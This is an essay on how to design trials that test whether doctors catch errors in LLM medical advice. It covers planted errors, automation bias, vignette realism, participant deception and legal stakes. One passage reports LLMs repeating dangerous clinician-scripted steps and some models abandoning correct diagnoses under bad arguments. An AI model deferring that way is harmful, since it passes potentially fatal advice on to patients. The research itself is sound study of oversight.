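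Experts then check whether the error matters to the patient. The rating method from Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark would work well for this. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, scored each possible action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's scores. A 1 meant that taking the action could severely harm the patient, a 9 meant that leaving it out could, and scores from 4 to 6 meant the balance was uncertain. Blood thinners for the man with the torn aorta, for example, should get a 1 from all three physicians. Wu and colleagues treated an action as severe only if all three physicians did, and otherwise moved it down a level. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three scores fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time.

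These ratings don't show whether a doctor could find the error. According to the Qazi error trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the planted errors "should be identifiable by trained doctors". This is the designers' judgment, which they could test in a pilot.

In a pilot, the researchers would show the flawed advice to similar doctors who won't take part in the trial, tell them it contains a mistake and ask them to find it. If nine in ten find the mistake when warned, but only five in ten catch it in the trial, where nobody has warned them, then most of the doctors who missed it could have caught it if they had looked. If only two in ten found it when warned, the trial would mainly test medical knowledge. The pilot can also show whether doctors recognise the altered advice by its style.

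### Too obvious, too obscure or arguable

If the AI diagnosed indigestion in the man with the torn aorta and recommended sending him home with an antacid, almost every doctor would object. A trial with errors this obvious would make oversight look excellent. It also couldn't show whether a warning or a training course improves oversight, because doctors would already catch almost every error without one.

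An error can also be too obscure. Suppose the AI correctly diagnoses the dissection and recommends the scan, but gives the two drugs for lowering the man's blood pressure in the wrong order. Doctors normally slow the heart first, because a drug that only widens the blood vessels can make the heart beat faster and put more strain on the tear. An intensive care specialist would probably notice the mistake, but many family doctors wouldn't know the rule. If they accepted the advice, we would learn little about how carefully they check an AI's work.

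Other planted errors are debatable. The advice might be to use an ultrasound probe in the gullet instead of a CT scan to look for a torn aorta. Either test can reveal one, and the choice depends partly on how stable the patient is and what the hospital has available. A doctor who accepts this advice may be making a good decision, but the trial would count it as over-reliance.

The planted diagnosis of heart attack is a better choice because it is plausible and dangerous but conflicts with the blood pressure readings. An expert reviewer might object that a torn aorta can block a coronary artery and so cause a heart attack, which would make the AI's diagnosis incomplete rather than wrong. Adding a normal electrocardiogram to the case would make the diagnosis more clearly wrong, but also easier for clinicians to reject. Removing ambiguity from a case often has this effect, which is one reason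 planted errors may be easier to catch than errors in practice.

Researchers can also avoid arguable errors by using published guidelines as the standard. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The physicians answered questions about urgency, risk and treatment, then reconsidered their answers after reading advice from GPT-4. The researchers judged both sets of answers against guidelines they had chosen in advance. If a planted recommendation contradicts such a guideline, a doctor who follows it has clearly made a mistake. However, researchers can then plant errors only where guidelines exist, which excludes many decisions on which a doctor might want advice.

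How hard an error is to catch also depends on who is looking. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries), with and without AI markings. Some of the AI's markings were false alarms, including an infundibulum, a harmless funnel-shaped widening at the start of an artery that can look like an aneurysm.

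On scans where the AI's markings were false alarms, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The false alarms therefore misled inexperienced readers but apparently not very experienced ones, although with so few readers the pattern could depend on one or two people.

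Describing a planted error as "identifiable by trained doctors" is incomplete unless researchers specify which doctors. The Qazi error trial was open to doctors with provisional as well as full registration, so an error that was easy for some participants may have been too hard for others to spot.

Because researchers control all this, the size of the effect in one trial is a poor guide to its size in another. Hudes reports in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that a 2026 preprint on neurocritical care found that 225 physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the advice was flawed, compared with 2.0% when it was sound.

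### Planted errors and natural errors

Instead of planting errors, researchers can study the ones a model makes by itself, but these accumulate slowly. With planted errors, the 22 doctors given flawed advice in the Qazi error trial had up to 66 chances to catch one.

Researchers who rely on natural errors may also overlook some of them. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians who rated the AI's summaries found 11 instances of inaccurate or invented information. There may have been more, since the count excludes any error that every rater missed. A protocol for a study of AI-written hospital discharge documents, *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, has the same weakness. The treating physician checks each document and records any errors under seven headings, including factual errors, omissions,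 contradictions and hallucinations (content with no basis in the source documents). These records are useful for describing what went wrong, but they omit any error the physician overlooks, so they can't be used to work out what share of the errors she catches.

Natural errors are representative of the mix of errors the model produces, whereas researchers plant whatever mix is convenient. The most convenient error is usually a false statement, such as a wrong diagnosis, because it is easy to write and score.

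The NOHARM results suggest that this choice leaves out most of the potential harm. Wu and colleagues tested 31 LLMs on the 100 cases and counted errors of commission (recommendations that could harm the patient) and errors of omission (failures to recommend something the patient needs). Severe errors occurred in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors in the first version of the paper. A later version, which covers newer models, also found that most of the potential harm came from omissions.

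If researchers planted 12 severe errors in these proportions, about nine would be omissions. The registrations of the Qazi error trial describe flawed diagnostic information instead, and one labels the altered advice "Recommendations with Hallucinations". The trial therefore appears to have tested how doctors respond to false statements, which were a less common source of severe harm than omissions in NOHARM.

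The 76.6% may not apply directly to other settings, because part of it comes from the way the benchmark works. When Wu and colleagues had a program choose actions at random, 63.9% of its severe errors were omissions, because the cases offered more ways to cause severe harm by leaving something out than by adding something. The other 13 points or so come from the LLMs' own tendency to omit things. Omissions also made up only about half of harmful errors of all severities.

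The scoring was also strict. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader often counted an action as missing when the model had only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned advice to the patient or follow-up, which a doctor might add routinely. The cases involved outpatients with puzzling but mostly non-urgent problems and called for complete management plans, which give a model more chances to leave something out than a diagnosis alone would.

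Even with these allowances, omissions cause too much of the harm for oversight trials to ignore, and doctors may handle them differently from false statements. If the advice wrongly says "heart attack", a doctor can check that against the blood pressure in each arm. If it correctly names the dissection but leaves out the scan, everything she reads is true, and she needs her own idea of what the plan should contain to notice the omission.

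Wu and colleagues later ran a randomised study in which physicians wrote plans with help from the model GPT-5.4. The physicians left out many appropriate actions that the AI had suggested. But their plans combined with all of the AI's suggestions would have scored higher than either their own plans or the AI's, so the physicians had thought of some things that the AI had missed.

Researchers can plant an omission by deleting a line from the advice, but the result is harder to interpret. If the deleted line recommended a scan and the doctor doesn't order one, the incomplete advice may have reassured her that the plan was finished, which is added harm, or she may never have thought of a scan, which is lost help. A trial of omissions therefore especially needs a group without advice to distinguish the two. In Skitka's flying experiment, students working without the automated aid noticed nearly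 all of the events that the aid failed to announce, so most of the misses among students who had it were added harm.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches by collecting severe mistakes that LLMs have actually made and showing the same ones to every doctor in a group. The researchers would know where each error was and could match the natural mix of omissions and false statements. The errors would still come disproportionately from hard cases, so the trial would again need a group working without advice.

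### Early trust and the share of wrong advice

Doctors usually encounter an AI system's first serious mistake after it has been right many times. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) recreated this sequence in an experiment that predates the trials of LLM advice. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for every image.

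In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the AI's suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which formed a training set, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. On those 12, accuracy fell to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and 45.5% among the most experienced.

The direction of the error also mattered. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than their more experienced colleagues to follow a suggestion that made the image look more suspicious than it was. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced readers. Beginners may feel that a false alarm is safer than a missed cancer, but the experiment did not test this. A trial that planted only falsely reassuring advice might have found a smaller difference between beginners and experts.

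Starting with ten correct suggestions probably made the radiologists more trusting, but the experiment can't show by how much because they all started that way. Measuring the effect would require a second group that saw wrong suggestions from the start.

Qazi and colleagues presented their six cases in random order so that doctors would not detect a pattern. The flawed-advice group received errors in three of the six cases, so about half of these doctors would see an error in their first case, and only one in 20 would see all three sound recommendations first. Few of them had a chance to learn to trust the recommendations during the trial, although many may have trusted ChatGPT already. If a run of sound advice makes doctors less careful, the trial may have underestimated how often doctors are misled by a system they have used for months.

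Choosing the share of cases with errors involves a similar compromise. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in the main set wrong, so 27 radiologists gave them 324 readings with wrong advice. At a more realistic error rate of 5%, each radiologist would have had to read 240 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions. But frequent errors can make doctors suspicious, and behaviour can change over a long series of cases. Sánchez treats evidence from such simulated reading experiments as a "signal", meaning that it suggests a hypothesis without demonstrating the effect.

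A high error rate distorts participants' behaviour least if they don't know the rate. A doctor who knows that exactly half of the recommendations are wrong can start rejecting advice just because she has already accepted too many, which no doctor would do with a real patient.

### Checking AI-written documents

Clinicians also review documents that an LLM has drafted from the patient's record. These drafts contain many small statements, so natural errors accumulate faster than in diagnostic advice, and researchers can study errors without planting them.

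*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 preprint about a trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomised 153 children being discharged into two groups. Staff wrote the discharge documents from standard templates for one group and from LLM drafts for the other. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with LLM drafts. According to Yesil, the errors were the model's own rather than planted, as one would expect with real patients.

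Clinicians removed 18 of the 22 statements (82%) that the model had added without support in the record, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations (27%) that it had expanded wrongly. An example of the second kind of error would be expanding "MS" to "mitral stenosis" when it stood for "multiple sclerosis". Even if each error counts as an independent observation, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 61% to 93% and 13% to 48%, but they don't overlap.

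Yesil concludes that doctors easily spot claims that lack support in the record but skim past plausible expansions of medical shorthand. That may be right, because an unsupported claim adds something the doctor doesn't remember, while a wrong expansion appears where the doctor expects a term. But the doctors may also have noticed some of the wrong expansions and left them in because they didn't matter. The assessors rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential.

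This absence of serious errors limits what the trial can show about oversight, because the clinicians may have removed every dangerous error or the model may have made none. Even with no serious discrepancies in 117 records, the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%, by the usual rule of thumb for zero events. Testing whether clinicians would catch a tenfold error in a child's drug dose would take either a much larger trial or a planted error in a simulated record.

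The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left most of the wrong abbreviations in place. Yesil sensibly concludes that hospitals should compare the model's original draft with the final record and count the remaining errors rather than the edits.

The same problem affects research on AI-drafted replies to patients who message their doctors through a secure website, or portal. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. Most of the studies used simulated or anonymised messages. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they sent.

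*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), one of the larger studies in routine care, followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the AI-drafted responses, and usage rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the prompt. The researchers analysed records of how staff used the drafts and planted no errors in them.

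The low usage doesn't show that staff were good at catching errors, because a doctor may also discard a draft that is too long, doesn't sound like her or answers a message that needs no reply. The system in New York wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Usage figures therefore can't show whether staff relied on the drafts too much, too little or appropriately.

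Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 real messages between more than 10,000 patients and their primary care doctors, and measured how closely AI-generated draft replies matched what a doctor would write. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The missing questions are omissions, like those in NOHARM, and a doctor who only checks whether each sentence is true will not notice them.

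This research is a good guide to which errors to plant, but it is less useful for estimating how many a clinician would miss, because that requires knowing every error in each draft before the clinician sees it. Researchers could remove questions from realistic drafts and insert wrong abbreviations, in roughly the proportions in which models make these errors, and then count how many remain in the version the clinician is ready to send.

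### What participants are told

A trial with planted errors involves some deception, because it can't test whether doctors catch wrong advice if they already know which advice is wrong. The researchers have to decide how much to tell the doctors.

Researchers could tell doctors only that they will see advice from ChatGPT. They could add that AI systems make mistakes, which is true but doesn't reveal that the researchers have planted some. Or they could disclose that they may have altered some of the advice, without saying where. The last option is the most honest but probably distorts behaviour the most, since doctors who know about planted errors will look for them. The trial would then tend to underestimate how often doctors miss errors at work.

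A general warning that the AI can make mistakes seems to distort a trial's results less. Skitka told the student participants that the automated aid could fail, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Such a warning is also realistic, because most doctors know that LLMs make mistakes. The doctors in the Qazi error trial had completed a course on the limits of LLMs, so they too had at least a general warning.

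It is less clear what these doctors knew about the planted errors. *Trust or Verify?*, a registration of the trial, discloses in its public description that some recommendations would contain deliberately flawed information, but the number of flawed cases was in a field marked as hidden. The registry published the description on 30 April 2025, seven weeks before the trial began, so a participant who looked it up could have learned about the errors. An ethics board at the Lahore University of Management Sciences had approved the trial, but the public registrations contain neither the wording of the consent form nor a plan for telling the doctors about the errors afterwards.

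Researchers should give both groups the same information about possible errors in the advice. If they warn only the doctors who receive flawed advice, the groups will differ in how suspicious they are as well as in the advice they receive. Researchers can tell everyone that "some participants may see altered recommendations", which is true and doesn't reveal who is in which group.

Participants can also consent to the deception itself. In the consent form, the researchers would explain that they are withholding or misdescribing some details of the study and will reveal the truth at the end. Doctors who dislike the idea can decline, though those who agree may be a little more suspicious than usual. This approach would also suit experiments like that of Dratsch and colleagues, in which the AI system itself was not real.

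There is a strong case for allowing some deception, because researchers can't otherwise observe how doctors respond to errors they don't expect, and a vignette exposes no patient to the wrong advice. However, the doctors return to real patients afterwards, and one who has read a confidently worded false statement about a drug may remember the statement but forget where she read it. Researchers therefore need to debrief participants on which recommendations were wrong, why, and what the right answers were.

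Debriefing participants early protects patients better, but participants may then talk to colleagues who haven't yet taken part. The Qazi error trial ran for eight weeks, long enough for this to happen. If researchers wait until the last participant has finished, some doctors will hold a false belief for much of the trial.

Researchers can reduce this risk through their choice of errors. A doctor who believes a false blood pressure reading for an invented patient learns nothing false about medicine, but one who believes a wrong dose for a common drug might prescribe it the next day. Researchers who want to delay the debriefing can plant errors about the particular patient, and keep false general statements for trials in which they can correct them before the doctor leaves.

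## How realistic the cases and the setting are

A planted error may be easier or harder to catch in a trial than at the bedside, depending on how closely the trial resembles practice (its ecological validity). A trial can be realistic in some respects and artificial in others, so it helps to look separately at the case, the information the doctor receives, her interaction with the AI, the time she has and what she stands to lose.

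### Where the cases come from

Goh and colleagues took their six vignettes from a pool of 105 unpublished cases based on real patients, which came from an influential earlier study of diagnostic software. Four physicians on the team agreed to cover a broad range of diseases and to exclude exceedingly rare cases and simple ones with few plausible diagnoses. Each reviewed at least 50 cases and picked at least ten, and the four then settled on a shared list. The team used six cases because nobody in the pilot tests finished more than six in an hour.

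The researchers also replaced phrases that would have given the diagnosis away, such as changing "livedo reticularis" to "purple, red, lacy rash". The medical term points to a short list of diseases, but with a real patient a clinician would first have to recognise the rash.

If the cases had been published, a model might have memorised them from its training data and given better advice than it would on a new patient. Doctors who had read them might also have rejected planted errors from memory.

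The selection makes the vignettes harder than a doctor's usual cases. That suits a trial of diagnostic reasoning, because simple cases would not separate good reasoners from poor ones. But an oversight trial with the same cases would show little about how doctors handle wrong advice on routine problems, where they might spot the error at once or accept it out of habit.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used 15 breast imaging cases about fictional patients, presented as text. Two radiologists specified each woman's age, whether she had reached menopause and whether her findings should be benign, intermediate or malignant. ChatGPT-4 Turbo then wrote the cases, and the radiologists edited them and agreed on the right answers. Each case had one version with an accurate AI estimate of cancer risk and another with an estimate that was wrong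 by at least 33 percentage points. The 20 participants, all radiologists in training, each saw only one version of each case, once.

The 20 trainees chose the right management in 84.0% of cases with an accurate estimate and 67.3% of cases with a wrong one. Nearly all of the drop came from the ten less experienced trainees, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. On malignant cases, their correct answers fell from 23 out of 25 to 12 out of 25. The ten advanced trainees' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

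Synthetic cases let the researchers show the same case with right and wrong advice, and use equal numbers of benign and malignant cases, without waiting for suitable patients. However, a model that has to write findings "consistent with" cancer will probably write typical ones, which make a falsely reassuring risk estimate easier to reject. This may partly explain why wrong advice hardly affected the advanced trainees. The right answers were also only the opinion of two radiologists, because synthetic cases have no biopsy results to check them against.

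### Information that someone else has gathered

The trainees read descriptions of breast scans rather than the scans themselves, so someone else had already found and described each abnormality. A wrong AI suggestion could therefore affect only how the trainees interpreted an abnormality, whereas with a real mammogram it can also affect whether the radiologist sees it.

This may be one reason the advanced trainees coped much better with wrong suggestions than even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, who read real mammograms. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

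The vignettes in Goh and colleagues' trial also contained findings that clinicians had selected and summarised. A doctor reading such a summary can assume that most of it matters. In the invented case of the man with the torn aorta, the different blood pressures in his arms would stand out in a ten-line vignette, but in a hospital record they might be two readings among dozens, taken an hour apart by different nurses.

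Clinicians often don't collect much of the information that a vignette would give them. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* reports on 97 visits to clinics in rural China by standardised patients, who are actors trained to present the same illness in the same way to every clinician. When the actors presented with diabetes, clinicians completed an average of about 5 of the 29 recommended questions and examinations. Clinicians in better-equipped clinics would presumably do better, but they too have to decide what to ask.

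Vignettes are a limited test of human oversight for two reasons. The AI receives the same tidy summary as the doctor, so its sound advice may be better than what it could produce from a messy record. And a doctor who catches an error in a vignette has shown that she can recognise a contradiction on the page, which is easier than suspecting one and looking for the evidence.

Researchers could give doctors the full record instead, but each case would take longer, so each doctor would complete fewer. The researchers would also no longer control who saw the clue that contradicts the planted error. They would have to log which pages each doctor opened to distinguish doctors who ignored the clue from those who never found it.

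### Fixed advice and live chat

When researchers fix the advice beforehand, as in the Qazi error trial, every doctor in a group gets the same advice. At work, a doctor who consults a chatbot types her own question, and what she types affects the answer.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight LLMs in 21 versions, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. No doctors took part in the main experiments, and the researchers scripted the clinician's side of the chat.

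Each model first worked on the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models were on average 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it than when they worked alone. When the list left it out, they were 5.4 points less likely to include it. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement probably came from copying the clinician's list.

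When the list lacked the right diagnosis, GPT-4o included that diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. Expert raters placed some of the scripted next steps in the most severe category, potential death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these steps, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1% in its high-reasoning setting.

Scripted input may be more complete than what a busy doctor would type, but real doctors' reasoning had a similar effect. Lopez and colleagues also used data from the trial by Everett and colleagues. GPT-4o's list had at least three diagnoses in common with the doctor's in 8.3% of cases before the model received the doctor's reasoning, and in 79.4% afterwards.

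GPT-4o also supplied the recommendations in the Qazi error trial. If the doctors in that trial had typed their first impressions into a live chat, its replies would probably have supported many of those impressions, and each doctor would have faced a different set of errors. A doctor who writes "sudden chest pain, probably a heart attack" and leaves out the blood pressure in each arm may get mistaken advice to treat a heart attack, even though no researcher planted the error.

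Live chat gives doctors another way to catch an error. A doctor who asks why the pressure differs between the man's arms may prompt the model to reconsider. Whether this works depends partly on the model. When the scripted clinician in Lopez and colleagues' study disputed a diagnosis over several turns, some models readily changed their answers and others did not. Bad arguments could still mislead otherwise resistant models.

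Fixed advice therefore removes one source of errors and one means of correcting them, so it could increase or reduce over-reliance. A trial could combine the two approaches by giving every doctor the same fixed recommendation, containing the planted error, and then letting them question the model, with every transcript saved. The doctors' conversations would differ, which would make their scores more variable and require a larger trial. The researchers would also need to read the transcripts to tell whether the doctor had caught the error or the model had withdrawn it.

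### A simulated intensive care unit

An experiment reported in 2023, before the trials of LLM advice, recreated much more of the clinical setting. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient was a mannequin that the doctor could examine. The room had a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the bedside nurse. The doctors wore glasses that tracked where they looked.

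For each patient, the doctor chose an hourly dose of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. She then saw doses recommended by what she believed was an AI system and could change her own. Finally, she said whether she would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Two of the six were unsafe, with doses that were far too high or too low. The advice for the first patient was always safe, so that the doctors could build some trust in the system.

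The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Junior doctors asked for a senior opinion in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for senior doctors.

Eye tracking showed that the doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 960 fixations compared with 700. But they did not look significantly more at the AI's explanation, or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. They may have judged the doses mostly from what they already knew, which would work less well for an error hidden in the details of one patient's history.

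In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept their original decision. The other two, both junior, had planned to stop the unsafe recommendation but then accepted it.

A written vignette would have missed the request for senior help and the persuasive nurse, each of which changed some of the outcomes. The 83% is still a poor estimate of how well doctors would catch errors in a real unit, because the errors were extreme and asking doctors whether to stop each recommendation prompts them to check it. It is also hard to say how many rejections of safe recommendations reflect under-reliance, because doctors disagree about the best treatment for sepsis. Their doses for the same patient varied widely even before they saw the AI's advice.

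The simulation was well equipped, but the task was unfamiliar to the doctors. Many participants pointed out that intensive care doctors usually set a target for the patient's blood pressure and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it.

### Reviewing a consultation without knowing who held it

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, designed their study around oversight. Their team at Google built g-AMIE, an LLM system that interviews patients by text chat but leaves diagnosis and treatment advice to a doctor. After the interview, it writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. The overseeing doctor reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

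Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, performing each one three times: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who often work under a doctor's supervision. Twenty primary care physicians with a median of 12 years in practice then reviewed the consultations without knowing who had conducted them. The researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient.

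This design left gaps in the information that a vignette would have filled, because the overseeing doctors had to work with whatever the interviewer had found out. Each scenario had ten warning signs that a clinician might ask about. On average, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, the early-career physicians 40.0%, and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants 51.7%. A good clinician would not need to ask about all ten.

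The overseers approved the draft patient message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of g-AMIE's cases. Independent physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing, and judged that the edits improved them in 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases and made them worse in 21.7%. They also judged that the overseers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

These results are discouraging for anyone who expects a doctor's review to improve an AI's work, but g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios before any human review, so the overseers had more opportunities to introduce errors than to correct them. They may also have made edits that the raters gave no credit for, such as shortening a long note. Vedadi and colleagues planted no errors, so the study can't show what share of serious mistakes the overseers would have caught.

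The overseers did not know which consultations g-AMIE had conducted, although some may have guessed because its notes were much longer. This blinding makes the comparison with human interviewers fairer. It also largely removes automation bias from the study, because overseers could not knowingly defer to a machine, but doctors who oversee AI at work know that they are doing so. To study automation bias, researchers could tell half of the overseers who had written each note.

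The method would suit planted errors. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated inflammation of the gallbladder as less likely. The patient's description of the pain was in the transcript, which overseers could read. Researchers could introduce similar errors into the notes and record whether overseers went back to the transcript.

### Time pressure

Doctors in the Qazi error trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors spent about nine minutes per case, with a median of 519 seconds for those with GPT-4 and 565 seconds for those without it. The researchers told both groups to prioritise the quality of their answers over finishing all six cases.

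Nine uninterrupted minutes for one decision is more than doctors get in many emergency departments. A time limit also creates a different kind of pressure from a ringing phone, a nurse's question about another patient and a full waiting room. None of the studies by Goh, Qazi or Vedadi and their colleagues varied the time available, so they can't show how much less carefully doctors would check the AI's advice when rushed.

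Oversight often appeals to hospitals because it saves time. Reviewing a g-AMIE consultation took doctors about 40% less time than conducting a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. If a hospital fills the saved time with more patients, doctors will have to check the AI's work faster than they did in the g-AMIE study.

Researchers can add time pressure by randomly giving some doctors a shorter limit, but they will lose data. Even with an hour, the 50 doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial completed 244 of a possible 300 cases. With half the time, many more cases would go unfinished, and the most careful doctors might finish the fewest. An analysis that pooled all completed cases would then give the most weight to the doctors who checked least. Setting a separate limit for each case avoids this problem but makes the task more artificial.

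### What the doctor stands to lose

Goh and colleagues offered trainee doctors $100 and fully qualified doctors up to $200 for completing the study, whatever they answered. Doctors risk nothing by overruling an AI system in such a trial, whereas at work they could harm a patient and face a lawsuit.

Several experiments have examined how juries might treat a clinician who oversees AI advice. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports one in which 282 people read about a patient with a possible brain bleed. An AI system correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage.

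Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (74.7%) when they read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. They did so in 74 of 140 cases (52.9%) when they read that he had looked at it first without the AI and then again with it. The radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions.

An earlier study with more than 1,300 participants found that people blame radiologists more for missing an abnormality if AI has detected it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One of the researchers argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this gives radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI. The extra scans and tests that result cost patients money and worry them.

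Doctors in a vignette trial have no such incentive, so the trial may underestimate how often doctors accept wrong advice at work. But responsibility can also make people more careful. In Mosier and colleagues' study, pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more often. A trial without real stakes could therefore also overestimate how often doctors accept wrong advice.

The legal incentive may also depend on what the AI recommends. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American and German adults and German physicians to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected that advice.

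When the AI recommended standard care, the American participants rated the doctor's reasonableness 5.45 out of 7 on average if he accepted the advice and 4.74 if he rejected it. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, which the researchers found statistically equivalent. Both German groups showed the same pattern.

This suggests that a doctor takes little legal risk by rejecting AI advice that is plainly unorthodox, such as a wildly excessive dose, but more by rejecting advice that looks standard. Blood thinners for a supposed heart attack, for example, look standard and are dangerous only because the diagnosis is wrong. If doctors respond to legal risk, a trial without stakes may underestimate over-reliance most for errors of this kind.

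All of these juror studies are vignette experiments, in which participants read a short summary, heard no witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors. AJMC (2026) notes that the study of single and double readings can't predict real verdicts, and that reading a scan twice may not protect a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality. None of the juror studies measured whether fear of being sued changes doctors' decisions.

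Researchers can raise the stakes a little by paying for correct answers or by telling doctors that a senior colleague will review their decisions, but they can't ethically recreate the prospect of harming a patient. These incentives also complicate the comparison between groups, because a doctor who expects a review may try to guess what the reviewer wants.

### Vignette scores and real practice

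Peabody and colleagues tested whether vignettes measure the care doctors actually give. In a 1997 trial, published as *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), they first compared vignettes with standardised patients and medical records for four common outpatient conditions. For a larger study, *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, they recruited 144 of 163 eligible doctors at four American medical centres.

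In the larger study, the doctors provided 73% of recommended care when they saw the actors, according to UCSF (2004). They scored 68% on vignettes of the same cases and 63% when researchers judged them by their medical records. The vignette scores were closer than the record scores to the scores with the actors at all four sites and for doctors at every level of training.

*Vignette Research Methodology*, a review of the method, cites these results as evidence that vignettes are valid. The results do support using vignettes to measure how well a group of doctors handles common outpatient problems, but a group's average can be accurate even if many individual scores are wrong. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, which aimed to extend this work to emergencies, notes that earlier studies had not validated vignettes for complex management.

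The larger problem for oversight trials is that Peabody and colleagues measured what doctors do without AI advice. Suppose doctors working alone score 73% with actors and 68% on vignettes. Flawed advice might lower the score with actors by 5 points and the score on vignettes by 25, if doctors are more willing to follow a computer's advice when nobody is sitting in front of them. The validation studies could not have detected this, because they checked only unaided scores, and a trial of flawed advice estimates how much the advice changes those scores.

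Doctors can perform worse in a laboratory study than at work. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms in a laboratory study that included images they had already read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic, and their performance had varied less from one reader to another.

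The radiologists may have taken more care when a real woman was waiting for the result, or done better in a familiar routine. The laboratory set was also enriched, with more abnormal images than a radiologist would normally see, which may have changed how they judged each one. Whatever the reason, the finding weakens any claim that oversight trials must understate the problem, because doctors may catch some errors at work that they would let pass in an experiment.

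### The price of realism

More realistic studies need not produce fewer decisions, as the following counts show.

| Study | Doctors who received or reviewed AI advice | Decisions on AI advice | Decisions with advice made wrong on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi error trial | 44 | up to 264 | up to 66 |
| Breast imaging simulation | 20 | 300 | 150 |
| Intensive care simulation | 38 | 228 | 76 |
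| g-AMIE study | 20 | 60 | 0 |

The intensive care simulation collected slightly more decisions on unsafe advice than the Qazi error trial by using the same doctors in every condition, but each decision required a simulation suite and a researcher to play the nurse. The g-AMIE study needed even more people: 20 overseers, 40 clinicians to hold the comparison consultations, 19 to rate the results, and a group of actors. Most vignette trials could recruit several times as many doctors for the same effort.

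Realism can also make scores more variable, so that a trial needs more doctors. Goh and colleagues planned their trial assuming a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points. The number of doctors needed to detect a given difference rises with the square of the standard deviation. If live chat and incomplete information raised the standard deviation by half, to 24.3 points, a trial would need 2.25 times as many doctors. But the radiologists in Gur and colleagues' study varied less in the clinic, so a familiar setting might offset some of the extra variation.

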